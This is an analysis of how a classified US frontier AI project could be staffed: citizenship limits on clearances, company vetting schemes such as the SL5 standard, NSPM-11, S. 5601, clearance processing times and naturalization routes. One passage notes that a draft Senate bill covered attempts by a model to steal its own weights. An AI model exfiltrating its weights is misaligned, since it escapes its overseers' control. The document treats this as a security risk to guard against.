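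Both c and w depend partly on policy. A president who wanted particular foreign researchers could ask Congress to make them citizens quickly, as Britain did with Frisch. A government can also lower c in an evening, as the June order did. Higher pay, a better location or a frightening event might raise w, but the monitoring and remote sites that the Harris brothers suggest would probably lower it.

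Finally, a researcher who starts a year late counts as much toward the 270 as one who starts tomorrow. On a two-year project, a six-month wait for everyone would reduce the work of 270 people to that of about 200. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese companies at about seven months in early 2026, so a long enough wait could do as much harm as a refusal. Researchers could continue their usual work while they waited only if it had not already become classified.

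### What each side disputes

The widest disagreement is over N. Aschenbrenner wants a few hundred people, while Cheng and Katzke describe an industry of tens of thousands. jhallard agrees with Aschenbrenner that a small group matters most, and concludes that losing a handful of its members would do serious damage. Others would keep N very small by clearing only a few researchers and vetting the rest inside their companies. N may also fall without a government decision, as AI systems take over more of the research. jhallard thinks officials might do best to wait for that, because a company that depends on 15 executives is easier to control than one that depends on 200 researchers.

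Both sides agree that the current rules would exclude many researchers, though published estimates of the non-citizen share vary. The Harris brothers want to change those rules, but Cowen's account of the June order suggests that the US government may tighten them instead when it is alarmed.

Engineers could fail vetting because of past drug use, foreign relatives or polygraph tests, and the time vetting takes may matter more than how many people fail. Vetting gets less attention, perhaps because most people assume that well-paid engineers would pass.

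The share of researchers willing to join, w, is the hardest share to estimate in advance. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to see joining as a duty, while jhallard expects the most valuable ones to leave first. Researchers' past statements and actions on secret work give some guidance, as does the experience of Chinese-born scientists whom the government has investigated. But w also depends on the offer, including who the employer would be, and on what other work is open to those who refuse.

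## The case for clearing a few and vetting the rest inside the companies

A middle position would clear only a small group, mainly people who run models for agencies or need to read intelligence about threats to the company. Most researchers would stay in private companies without clearances, and their employer would vet each of them according to how much harm they could do with their access. Using the example shares from earlier, a company that wanted 50 cleared employees would have to approach about 185 people, and the 135 who didn't get clearances could keep their jobs.

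Nobody seems to have set out the whole arrangement in one place. Its parts come from separate work on export controls, protecting models from foreign spies, and bringing outside experts into government.

### Technology control plans

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) makes the fullest legal argument for company vetting, starting from export law. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades by writing technology control plans, which specify which employees may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

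AI companies would have to adapt the usual plan. An aerospace company keeps its controlled information in files and can log who opens them, but an AI model can produce controlled information on demand. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive restricted technical data in the answer. The article therefore proposes that companies log what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer.

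They would also vary the vetting by employees' work. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or hacking abilities, would go through a review of their foreign contacts, covering regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. This test comes from the arms-export rules, which in some circumstances let a company use it instead of excluding people by nationality. That exemption covers foreign companies that already have permission to receive American defense technology, so an American AI company could copy the method but couldn't use the exemption.

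The company would most closely scrutinize the few people who could disable a model's safeguards or move its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it). For these people, it would adapt the government's 13 guidelines for clearances and use a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

The contacts review could cover many more people than the authors expect. They think most staff would never need to see controlled information, but engineers at AI companies increasingly do their ordinary work with internal models, which are often more capable than the public ones. If Anthropic's technical staff routinely use unreleased versions of Claude, most of them (perhaps 1,300 to 2,650 people) would need the review. The company could restrict access to fewer people, but that would slow the work of those who lost it.

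Vetting also wouldn't remove the need for export licenses. According to Just Security, existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but none covers Chinese nationals. Companies must apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. For military technical data, the policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals, so companies would probably have to keep them off some weapons-related tests.

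The October arrest at OpenAI gives some idea of what these checks might catch. According to a Washington Post report that Infobae carried in Spanish, the engineer had studied at MIT, worked at Meta, obtained a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. He would probably have passed a check of status and lists. A contacts review would have found that he was a part-time partner in a venture capital fund whose other partners include a Saudi prince. That tie was lawful and public, so a reviewer might reasonably have approved him anyway. Prosecutors have not charged him with spying for a foreign government.

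The alleged device was also in a conference room, and grading people by their access to models does little to protect conversations. OpenAI says it found the device in a security sweep, probably two days after someone planted it.

### The Security Level 5 staff rules

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules. It is a draft written for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though the task force notes that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The term "Security Level 5" comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report and means protection that could plausibly defeat the most important operations of the most capable states. The draft describes such an operation as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

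Companies would sort their staff into five sensitivity levels. People at the lowest level would have baseline checks and sign a standard confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, investigators would interview employees and their references, and people at the highest level would accept intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave. Two people, at least one of them from the highest level, would have to approve important operations on the model weights.

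The protected computers would stand in windowless, shielded rooms built to standards that intelligence agencies use for sensitive compartmented information. Two people at the highest level would have to be present at all times. Anyone below that level, including people at the second-highest, would need an escort throughout the visit.

These rules could require top-level vetting for far more than a few people. The draft places every access point to the protected network inside the secured rooms, and the company would develop and train its models on that network. A researcher would need top-level vetting or an escort all day. In a working version updated in June 2026, the SL5 Task Force applies the vetting rule to unescorted access to the weight enclaves, the isolated systems that hold the models. This version could cover a much smaller group.

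The enclaves also rely on technical controls that reduce how much a company has to trust each researcher. Researchers would submit code for testing and approval before it ran, rather than writing it interactively inside an enclave. Physical limits on outgoing data would make it hard to copy the weights even if other defenses failed. A researcher could then direct the training of a model without being able to remove its weights. The company could choose the custodians of the weights partly because they were easy to clear, and its best scientists would not need to be.

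Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but leave open whether private vetting is good enough against such an opponent. They think companies may eventually need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. The June version says companies could either form a partnership with the government that uses official investigators or set up their own vetting levels. The task force expects the partnership to give stronger assurance, but says it may depend on new legal authority.

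*AI Security Priorities* (2026), written by security researchers, also recommends clearance-like systems inside the companies, run by staff who understand how officials adjudicate clearances. It proposes that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center give companies unclassified information about how foreign states target their employees. Companies would then know what to look for, but not whether an intelligence agency had already noticed a particular applicant.

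### The obstacle in California

Most of the leading companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report.

These protections make sense for an ordinary job but cause problems when investigators are looking for foreign agents. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. A candidate who was working for a foreign service could use the report to learn what investigators knew.

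Just Security offers two remedies. The government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. Or Congress could override the California procedures, and similar ones in other states, only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

The first remedy has a drawback that the article does not discuss. When agencies refuse someone a clearance, they normally give written reasons and a chance to appeal. If a company moved an employee to other work on a secret recommendation, the employee might get neither, and might not know that the government was involved. Researchers with family abroad would have the most reason to worry. The second remedy needs an act of Congress.

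### What the government has offered

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, a week before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its best models. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies to secure the companies' technology. The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and better protection for data centers.

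Officials could satisfy this order without vetting anyone, because vetting is only one of the things the partnerships may include. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, also describes the effort as voluntary, so an unwilling company could keep its current practices.

The same memorandum gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" a national security reserve of AI experts from outside government, who would support federal work as needed. It does not set the reserve's size or its members' pay, and it does not guarantee them clearances.

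Both deadlines fell on October 3. As of early December, the government does not appear to have announced either a vetting partnership or a working reserve. Nine days after the deadline, Scott Kupor, the director responsible for the reserve, discussed outside audits, product liability and data centers in a television interview about AI policy, but MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* doesn't mention the reserve. In November, House Republicans proposed a separate pilot program to bring AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories into the federal cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Perhaps they didn't expect the reserve to meet that agency's needs.

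The lack of news is weak evidence about the vetting partnerships in particular, because an agency that had begun checking AI companies' employees against intelligence files would have little reason to publicize it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex.

### Reporting rules for Pentagon suppliers

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would use military contracts to learn how companies vet their staff. On September 29 they introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). It would cover companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The companies must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

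Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Pentagon would have to write rules requiring these companies to report how they vet personnel, limit access and prevent theft of their models. The companies would report with each bid and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report material security incidents, and would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of anything that posed an acute national security risk.

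The notice system grew out of a bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced in June. The draft from her office (2026) covered attempts by foreign adversaries to obtain sensitive information through insiders, "compromised personnel" and "covert affiliations", as well as attempts by a model to steal its own weights.

S. 5601 would not set a minimum standard for vetting. A company could report that it did very little vetting and still comply, though Pentagon officials might then prefer another supplier. The bill would also not cover companies that don't sell to the military. Anthropic is still in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models, and the department left it out of the agreements it made with eight companies in May.

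Banks himself argued in an October letter to the Pentagon and the White House budget office that private industry could not deal with the threat alone, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He asked the Pentagon to find out which assets the companies consider most sensitive, who has access to them and where the gaps are, which suggests the government doesn't already know.

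The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and has not become law. Banks has also worked on a reporting requirement for AI contractors in the annual defense bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. The defense bill is much more likely to pass than most bills.

### Bringing in outside experts during a crisis

If most experts stay in private companies, the government has to be able to call on them quickly when something goes wrong. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, November 2025) draws on interviews with people in government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and reviews the legal routes for hiring outsiders. It covers crises in which the government might need help within days, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI agent spreading across networks.

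They found three promising hiring routes, each with a serious limit:

| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | The government can hire from private companies | The expert can't do work that regular agency staff already do |
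| Schedule A appointment | The expert can do a wider range of work | No cost-sharing with the employer |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is useless for bringing in researchers from the AI companies, where much of the relevant knowledge is. Even the faster routes routinely take three to six months.

The researchers then describe four barriers that affect all the routes. Clearances take months, generally exclude non-citizens, and may put off people who have used drugs. Conflict-of-interest rules are also a barrier because many AI experts own shares or options in their employer, and few would sell them for a short government job. Agencies lack managers who can judge AI expertise, and may compete with one another for the same people. Finally, companies may refuse to lend their best staff in a crisis, when they need those people themselves.

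The institute makes six recommendations and thinks only one, a national AI reserve corps, might be sufficient alone. Its members would be vetted and cleared in advance, train together, and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The reserve in Trump's memorandum resembles this proposal but lacks the details that would make it work. The other recommendations include listing the AI experts agencies already employ, keeping outside experts on retainer, and creating a faster clearance route with more flexible rules on past drug use.

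The study covers short emergencies, so it offers little evidence on whether researchers would spend years on classified work. But its findings favor leaving cleared specialists on company payrolls. Contractors' employees don't go through federal hiring and usually don't have to sell their shares. Companies already employ cleared staff to run finished models, and could also have them investigate thefts or test new models for dangerous abilities.

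### Whether company vetting is enough

A company can search public records, interview references and monitor what employees do on its computers, but it cannot search classified files for a candidate's name or learn that a foreign intelligence service has approached the candidate's brother. The vetting help in Trump's memorandum could close part of this gap if agencies provide it. Until they do, a company that copies the government's 13 guidelines will apply them with much less information than a government adjudicator has.

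The difference in legal penalties is smaller than it looks, because criminal law also gives company secrets some protection. In January 2026, a former Google engineer was convicted of economic espionage for stealing confidential AI information to benefit businesses in China. Employees who steal from an uncleared laboratory can go to prison, though the government has to prove that they took trade secrets.

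Whether vetting inside companies would satisfy advocates of classification depends largely on what they most want to protect. Model weights are files, so a company can store them securely, restrict who has access and limit how fast anyone can copy them. Research ideas are harder to contain, because someone who understands a new training method can explain it over dinner. A company could apply need-to-know rules and give its strictest vetting to the dozens of people who, by Aschenbrenner's estimate, understand each breakthrough. But this would put many of its best researchers in the most closely watched group, including some whom the government would never clear. The researchers in that group might dislike this nearly as much as a classified project.

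Voluntary vetting also has the weakness that Aschenbrenner saw in voluntary security, since a strict company could lose researchers to laxer rivals. S. 5601 would not address this, because it would only make companies describe their vetting. A common minimum standard would address it without requiring anyone to hold a clearance.

Vetting researchers inside the companies would not satisfy people who want a government project so that officials, not chief executives, control the most powerful models. It may not satisfy officials worried about particular employees either. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the department's concerns, according to Infobae. He might still have been concerned if a review had examined those employees' contacts and approved them.

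Supporters of a classified project could still favor company vetting as preparation. The Security Level 5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt its full rules within six months of deciding to. A company that had adopted them would already have secured rooms, graded staff and completed questionnaires, so it would be much easier to turn into a classified company lab. Some researchers may resist the vetting for that reason.

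## How long it takes to clear a researcher

Even if a company had questionnaires ready for all its staff, the government would need months to clear them. An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, or eight months, according to the latest figures. Officials also publish much shorter figures, which leave out some steps or the slowest cases.

### What the official figures measure

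The Performance Accountability Council reports both investigation time, which covers only the investigators' work, and end-to-end time, which runs from the day an agency starts collecting information from a candidate to the day officials record their decision. It gives separate figures for "Moderate Risk" cases, which include Secret clearances, and "High Risk" cases, which include Top Secret, SCI and Q clearances and some sensitive jobs that don't involve secrets.

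For two decades, the official averages left out the slowest tenth of cases, under a standard Congress set in 2004. The council began counting every investigation in its report for April to June 2026. Tom Giancoli of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency did the same in September, when he presented the times for contractors' employees at an industry meeting. ClearanceJobs, a news and job site for people with clearances, published his figures.

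| Measure | Who it covers | Cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, April to June 2026 | High Risk, most of government | Fastest 90% | 67 days |
| Investigation only, April to June 2026 | High Risk, most of government | All | 82 days |
| End to end, January to March 2026 | High Risk, whole government | Fastest 90% | 148 days |
| End to end, September 2026 briefing | Top Secret, contractors | All | 243 days |

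The council's 57-day average for the end of March looks optimistic, because its next report gave an average of 90 days for the same quarter. Both figures cover only the fastest 90 percent. The council doesn't explain the difference, but investigations were speeding up at the time, so 57 days may be the average for the last weeks of the quarter and 90 days the average for all of it.

The contractor figure is the best guide for AI researchers, because they would stay on company payrolls under the main proposals for a classified project. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator, explains in another ClearanceJobs article that the government-wide average includes very many military recruits. An 18-year-old recruit usually has less history to check than a scientist who has lived in three countries.

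The 243 days consist of 20 for starting the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, which is now the longest stage. LaToya Coleman, who represents contractors on the government's industrial security advisory committee, asked at its March meeting why adjudication takes so long, according to the committee's report, NISPPAC (2026). Settling for Secret clearances, which average 197 days for contractors, would save only about six weeks because adjudication still takes 117 days.

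Top Secret/SCI access takes even longer. After the Top Secret decision, an agency must nominate a contractor's employee for access to its compartments, and Coleman complained that this step was inefficient and had not improved for more than a year. Polygraph tests require a separate wait. With these delays, many Top Secret candidates wait six months to a year or longer, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

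The investigation for the Energy Department's Q clearance should take about as long as one for Top Secret. The department then makes its own decision, and the council doesn't publish a separate time for that decision. A researcher at a nuclear laboratory who also needed intelligence material might have to wait for two agencies.

### What the auditors found

For *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recalculated some of the older figures from the case records of seven agencies that together account for more than 90 percent of clearance holders. It found that 36 of 42 statistics on processing time from mid-2024 were inaccurate, 14 of them by 20 percent or more.

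Most of the errors came from one mistake at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Its staff were supposed to remove the slowest tenth of cases once, by total time, and then average each stage over the rest. Instead they also removed the slowest tenth at every stage, so a case with a long adjudication could be left out of the adjudication average even if its total time was ordinary. This made every stage look faster than it was. At one agency, the mistake lowered the reported average time to start a case from 36 days to 28. In another instance, it made the Pentagon appear to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed.

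The agency made this mistake from 2020 to 2024 and corrected it for data from October 2024 onward, so the true improvement since then is probably larger than it appears in the published data. The correction may also explain part of the apparent slowdown in late 2024, when the average end-to-end time for High Risk cases rose from 183 to 199 days.

Official clearance times also left out the time candidates spent on the questionnaire, typically 3 to 10 days, and another 2 to 5 days if they had to correct it. Officials planned to start counting this time in fiscal 2026. A researcher with a decade of conferences and collaborators abroad could easily need more than ten days to complete the questionnaire.

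### Why the caseload fell, then rose

In 2014 the government dropped the contractor that did much of its investigative fieldwork, after the Justice Department accused the firm of submitting incomplete background checks. Officials could not replace the lost investigators quickly enough, and pending cases grew from about 190,000 that year to more than 700,000 in early 2018. They worked through that backlog in the first phase of the current vetting reform, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025).

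The caseload grew again, to about 259,000 in September 2024, then fell to about 101,000 in March 2026. The Performance Accountability Council credits the drop to changes in how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency works. Software approved more than 102,000 simple cases in 2025, and the council estimates that this saved about 41 days per case. The end of routine reinvestigations can explain only a small part of the drop, because agencies were requesting fewer than 8,000 a quarter in early 2025. The administration was also cutting the federal workforce, and slower hiring may also have reduced the caseload.

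By June 2026 the caseload had risen to 121,000, or to more than 152,000 in the Performance Accountability Council's supplementary figures. The council doesn't reconcile the two numbers. It attributes part of the rise to continuous vetting, where follow-up inquiries into alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The military and other agencies also submitted more people.

In 2016, a year after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people, the Pentagon began building a computer system that was supposed to prevent this kind of backlog. It planned to finish in 2019, missed several later dates and paused the work in early 2024, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee. It now expects to finish by the end of September 2027. It had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones by 2024, and expects to spend another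 $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because the managers have not worked out which delays would hold up the whole project. Anyone planning a classified AI project that starts in 2027 should probably assume that officials will still be using the old systems.

Artificial intelligence may help sooner. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted an official who said the agency was using AI "to make these little tiny decisions" before a human looked at the result. The 243-day average came three months later, although many of the cases behind it must have started before June.

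### If 2,000 researchers applied at once

The government can seldom clear anyone but US citizens. If a classified company lab submitted 2,000 researchers on the same day, all of them citizens, they would add about 1.7 percent to the 121,000 cases pending in June. The Performance Accountability Council counted 142,000 initial High Risk cases in the year to March 2026, or about 2,000 every five days.

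The clearance system as a whole could absorb the researchers, but the San Francisco area might still run short of investigators, because many of the people they had to interview would live in the same few cities. The council plans to add virtual interviews, which would ease the shortage.

The main obstacle is the time each case takes. If the lab submitted everyone on January 1 and each case took the average 243 days, the clearances would come through around September 1. The wait would take up a third of a two-year project, so the 270 people in the earlier staffing example would do the work of about 180. Eight months is also longer than jhallard's estimate of the American lead over Chinese companies.

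Average clearance times don't show how long the slowest cases take, and those might include many AI researchers. Henderson lists foreign involvement, money problems, criminal conduct and substance abuse as issues that can make a case take much longer. He says one applicant might wait 90 days and another 300, and criticizes the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for publishing averages without showing how widely the times vary.

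The council's two averages for April to June allow a rough estimate. If the fastest 90 percent of investigations took 67 days on average and all of them took 82, the average for the slowest tenth was:

(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days

That is more than three times as long as the others, counting only the investigation. The estimate assumes that both averages cover the same cases.

Frontier researchers would probably fall into the slow group more often than soldiers or office staff do. Many are naturalized citizens with parents abroad, and even those born in the United States tend to have foreign co-authors, foreign classmates and conference trips abroad to report. If three in ten investigations took 217 days and the rest took 67, the average would be 112 days instead of 82. Adjudication would probably take longer too, because officials must weigh each foreign tie and let a candidate respond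 before refusing a clearance. Large holdings of private shares and foreign investors may also cause delay by raising questions that an ordinary salary does not.

The wait would also vary within a team. Of ten members, four might be cleared by May, four more by September, and two might still be waiting the next spring. If one of those two were the person who understood the training code, the eight with clearances could not do much.

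### Shortcuts and their limits

The council estimates that about 80 percent of people who go through federal vetting start work after a preliminary determination. For High Risk jobs, that determination took an average of 24 days in April to June 2026. In 2025, 13 agencies saved an average of 132 days per person this way. But a preliminary determination doesn't give access to classified information, so a researcher whose models were already classified might have no work to do.

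For contractors, the equivalent is an interim clearance, which lets them see classified information while the investigation continues. The government publishes no average time for granting one, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on the ClearedJobs.Net blog. It also doesn't publish the share of applicants who get one. Officials grant interim clearances based on a clean questionnaire and a few quick checks, so candidates with relatives abroad or unexplained debts are the least likely to receive them. An interim Top Secret clearance doesn't automatically cover SCI or special access programs, because the agency in charge of them has to agree separately.

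A president can grant interim access more freely. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim Top Secret/SCI access of up to six months for incoming White House staff, according to *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* in Homeland Security News Wire. One of his aides reportedly worked for more than a year without completing the normal process, and had declined several times to begin it. Trump could do something similar for AI researchers, but six months is less than the average time to clear a contractor, so officials would have to extend many researchers' access or stop their classified work.

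Priority handling lets an agency move chosen cases to the front of the queue. It would help most with adjudication, where a file may spend much of its time waiting for someone to read it. The council's target for adjudicating High Risk cases is 15 days. If adjudicators met it for AI researchers and nothing else changed, the contractor average would fall from 243 days to 132. Moving 2,000 people ahead would delay everyone else only slightly. Priority would shorten the investigation less, because investigators wait on replies from people such as a former landlord in Toronto or a university registrar in Delhi, who have no reason to answer faster.

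An urgent need for staff doesn't guarantee quick clearances. In September 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances while it tried to rebuild after staff cuts. It was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Reusing an existing clearance is much faster. Within the Pentagon, officials take up to two days to accept a clearance when someone moves to a new organization and needs the same level or lower. A project could use this to hire cleared engineers from defense contractors or national laboratories, but few frontier researchers hold a clearance. Former holders who left government work more than five years ago have to go through initial vetting again. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous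 Vetting* that Coleman told the September meeting that unresolved alerts from continuous vetting had stopped some cleared employees from moving to new programs.

In an emergency, the 2009 executive order on classification lets the head of an agency share classified information with people who have no clearance, when necessary to counter an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland. Officials must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. They could use this power to ask a researcher how to stop a stolen model from spreading, but it would be a poor basis for employing hundreds of people for years.

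The government could avoid most of the delay by sponsoring researchers for clearances while their work was still unclassified. But this would give them months of warning that their work might become classified, and anyone who disliked the idea would have time to find another job.

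## Researchers who are not US citizens

Early sponsorship would not help researchers who aren't US citizens, because agencies reserve clearances for citizens. Green card holders are no more eligible than researchers on work visas. This rule largely determines c, the share of eligible researchers in the staffing formula, and nobody has published a reliable value for c.

### What the published figures count

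Articles about AI talent often use "foreign-born", "foreign-educated" and "non-citizen" interchangeably, but only citizenship decides who is eligible for a clearance. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai, earned a doctorate at Stanford and became an American citizen in 2022 is foreign-born and eligible. A researcher whose parents brought her from Seoul to Texas when she was four, and who has never studied anywhere else, is ineligible if she has only a green card.

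Just Security, citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Read literally, that includes Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who have since become US citizens. The non-citizen share must therefore be lower than 70 percent, but the figure doesn't show how much lower.

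MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, counted researchers who published at leading AI conferences and used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for their origin. According to an article in Just Security, 38 percent had earned that degree in China. The article dates the papers to the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, but MacroPolo released its latest count early in 2024, months before that meeting, so the papers are probably from 2022. A Chinese degree is also poor evidence of citizenship more than a decade later. And the leading companies now publish little of their best work, so a count of conference authors overrepresents professors and students.

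Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, said at a Capitol Hill event in April 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, according to a Washington Post report carried by Infobae. She also estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens, some of them Chinese. Her 300 presumably include people in Beijing, London and Paris who don't work for American companies. If, for example, 60 of the 150 non-Americans work abroad and all the Americans work at home, then 150 of the 240 top researchers in the United States, or about 63 percent, would be American. Mulligan was also arguing for easier immigration, which would help her employer, and the report doesn't include how she chose the 300.

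What a classified project needs to know is how many of the people who lead training at the five companies are citizens today. Since nearly all non-citizens are foreign-born, a rough version follows from two other numbers:

**c = 1 − f × (1 − n)**

Here f is the foreign-born share of researchers, and n is the share of those who have become citizens. About half of immigrants living in the United States have naturalized, but the rate is probably lower for AI researchers because they are mostly young and many arrived as graduate students. The table shows c for a plausible range of f and n.

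| Foreign-born share | 20% have naturalized | 35% have naturalized | 50% have naturalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The citizen share of 0.5 in the earlier staffing example now looks slightly low. With c at 0.6 and the other values unchanged, a project that wanted 1,000 researchers would get 324 instead of 270. The average could still mislead, because non-citizens may be concentrated in particular teams. A company where 60% of researchers are citizens might have only two citizens on the eight-person team that designs its training runs.

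The companies' own files would show roughly how many of their researchers are not US citizens. Every new employee in the United States states on a federal form, the I-9, whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. The forms go out of date when someone naturalizes, but they would give a much better estimate than conference papers. None of the companies appears to have published a count, and the political arguments of the past year have given them little reason to.

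### The citizenship rule and its exception

The rule comes from Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, and the Pentagon's security rules for contractors repeat it. A second passport doesn't by itself disqualify a US citizen, although adjudicators may ask about it. Because the rule rests on an executive order, a president could change it without Congress.

The order also contains the exception that became the Limited Access Authorization. An agency with "compelling reasons" may let a non-citizen with special expertise see some classified information for one program or contract. For contractors, the non-citizen must have an unusual skill that is urgently needed, and there must be no readily available citizen who has a clearance or could get one. The inventor of an important training method might qualify, but one of several hundred very good engineers probably wouldn't.

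The authorization excludes much of what a classified AI project would handle. It doesn't cover Top Secret material, intelligence information, codes and secure communications, information about nuclear weapons, or anything the government hasn't approved for release to the person's own country. The United States shares a great deal of classified information with Britain, Canada and Australia, so their citizens could still see useful material, but it shares almost none with China. Investigators must also be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life, which they can't do for years spent in China. A Chinese researcher who came to the United States for a doctorate in 2020 would therefore have to wait until about 2030 to meet that condition alone.

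These limits weaken the proposal by Jeremie and Edouard Harris to issue many more authorizations. Even if the president raised the ceiling to Top Secret, the release rule would still exclude citizens of China, the largest foreign source of elite AI researchers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 researchers are non-citizens and 200 of those are Chinese citizens. Opening the project to everyone else would raise c from 0.5 to 0.8. Raising it further would mean sharing secrets with citizens of China, whose government the project is trying to keep out, and few presidents would approve that.

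Classifying the work as Secret instead of Top Secret would have a similar effect for citizens of close allies, without a change to the ceiling. An allied government can also vouch for its own citizens, as Britain did for its mission to Los Alamos in 1943. That might suit a joint project with Google DeepMind staff in London. It would be less useful for a British researcher who has lived in San Francisco since graduating, because British investigators would have to ask their American colleagues about most of the person's adult life.

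### Becoming a citizen in time

The other way to make a researcher eligible is to make them a citizen. Under ordinary naturalization, an applicant must have been a permanent resident for five years, or three if married to and living with a citizen. They must have spent at least half of that time in the country, show good moral character, pass tests in English and civics, and take an oath.

The five years begin when a researcher gets a green card, and many researchers first spend longer than that on student and work visas. A student who started a doctorate in 2019 and got a green card in 2027 could become a citizen in 2032. After the average wait for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, they would start classified work in 2033. Citizens of India and China tend to wait longest for green cards because no single country's citizens can normally receive more than 7 percent of those issued each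 year.

Some Chinese researchers face a further obstacle. The immigration act bars people who belonged to a Communist party in the ten years before they applied. It makes exceptions for membership that was involuntary, ended before the age of 16, or was needed to get work or other essentials. The Chinese Communist Party recruits strong students, so some excellent scientists will have joined and will have to explain why.

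Section 316(f) of the immigration act offers a faster route to citizenship for someone who has made an extraordinary contribution to national security or to American intelligence. It waives the normal residence period and the bar on Communists, but the applicant must have lived in the country for at least a year, and the director of the CIA, the Attorney General and the head of the immigration service must all agree. The act allows no more than five such naturalizations a year. If half of the 500 to 1,500 people who plausibly lead training are non-citizens, naturalizing all 250 to 750 of them this way would take 50 to 150 years.

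The wording of Section 316(f) is also a problem, because the contribution has to come before the citizenship. The provision works well as a reward for a defector, but someone who has never done secret work would find it a poor recruitment offer. A separate law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, including their families, as permanent residents. That would help a few researchers living abroad, but it wouldn't by itself make them eligible for a clearance.

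Military service is a quicker route to citizenship. During a period of hostilities, a foreigner who serves honorably can naturalize without any fixed period of residence, and the period that began on September 11, 2001 has lasted for decades. From 2009 to 2016, the Pentagon used this rule to enlist about 10,000 foreigners, mostly for their languages or medical training, through a program called Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest. Officials stopped taking recruits when they began to doubt that they could vet them properly, and many who had already signed up waited years for background checks. The program shows that the government can offer citizenship for skills it wants, but that vetting may be the slower part. Few AI researchers seem likely to enlist, and the scientists at Los Alamos refused to join the Army even in wartime.

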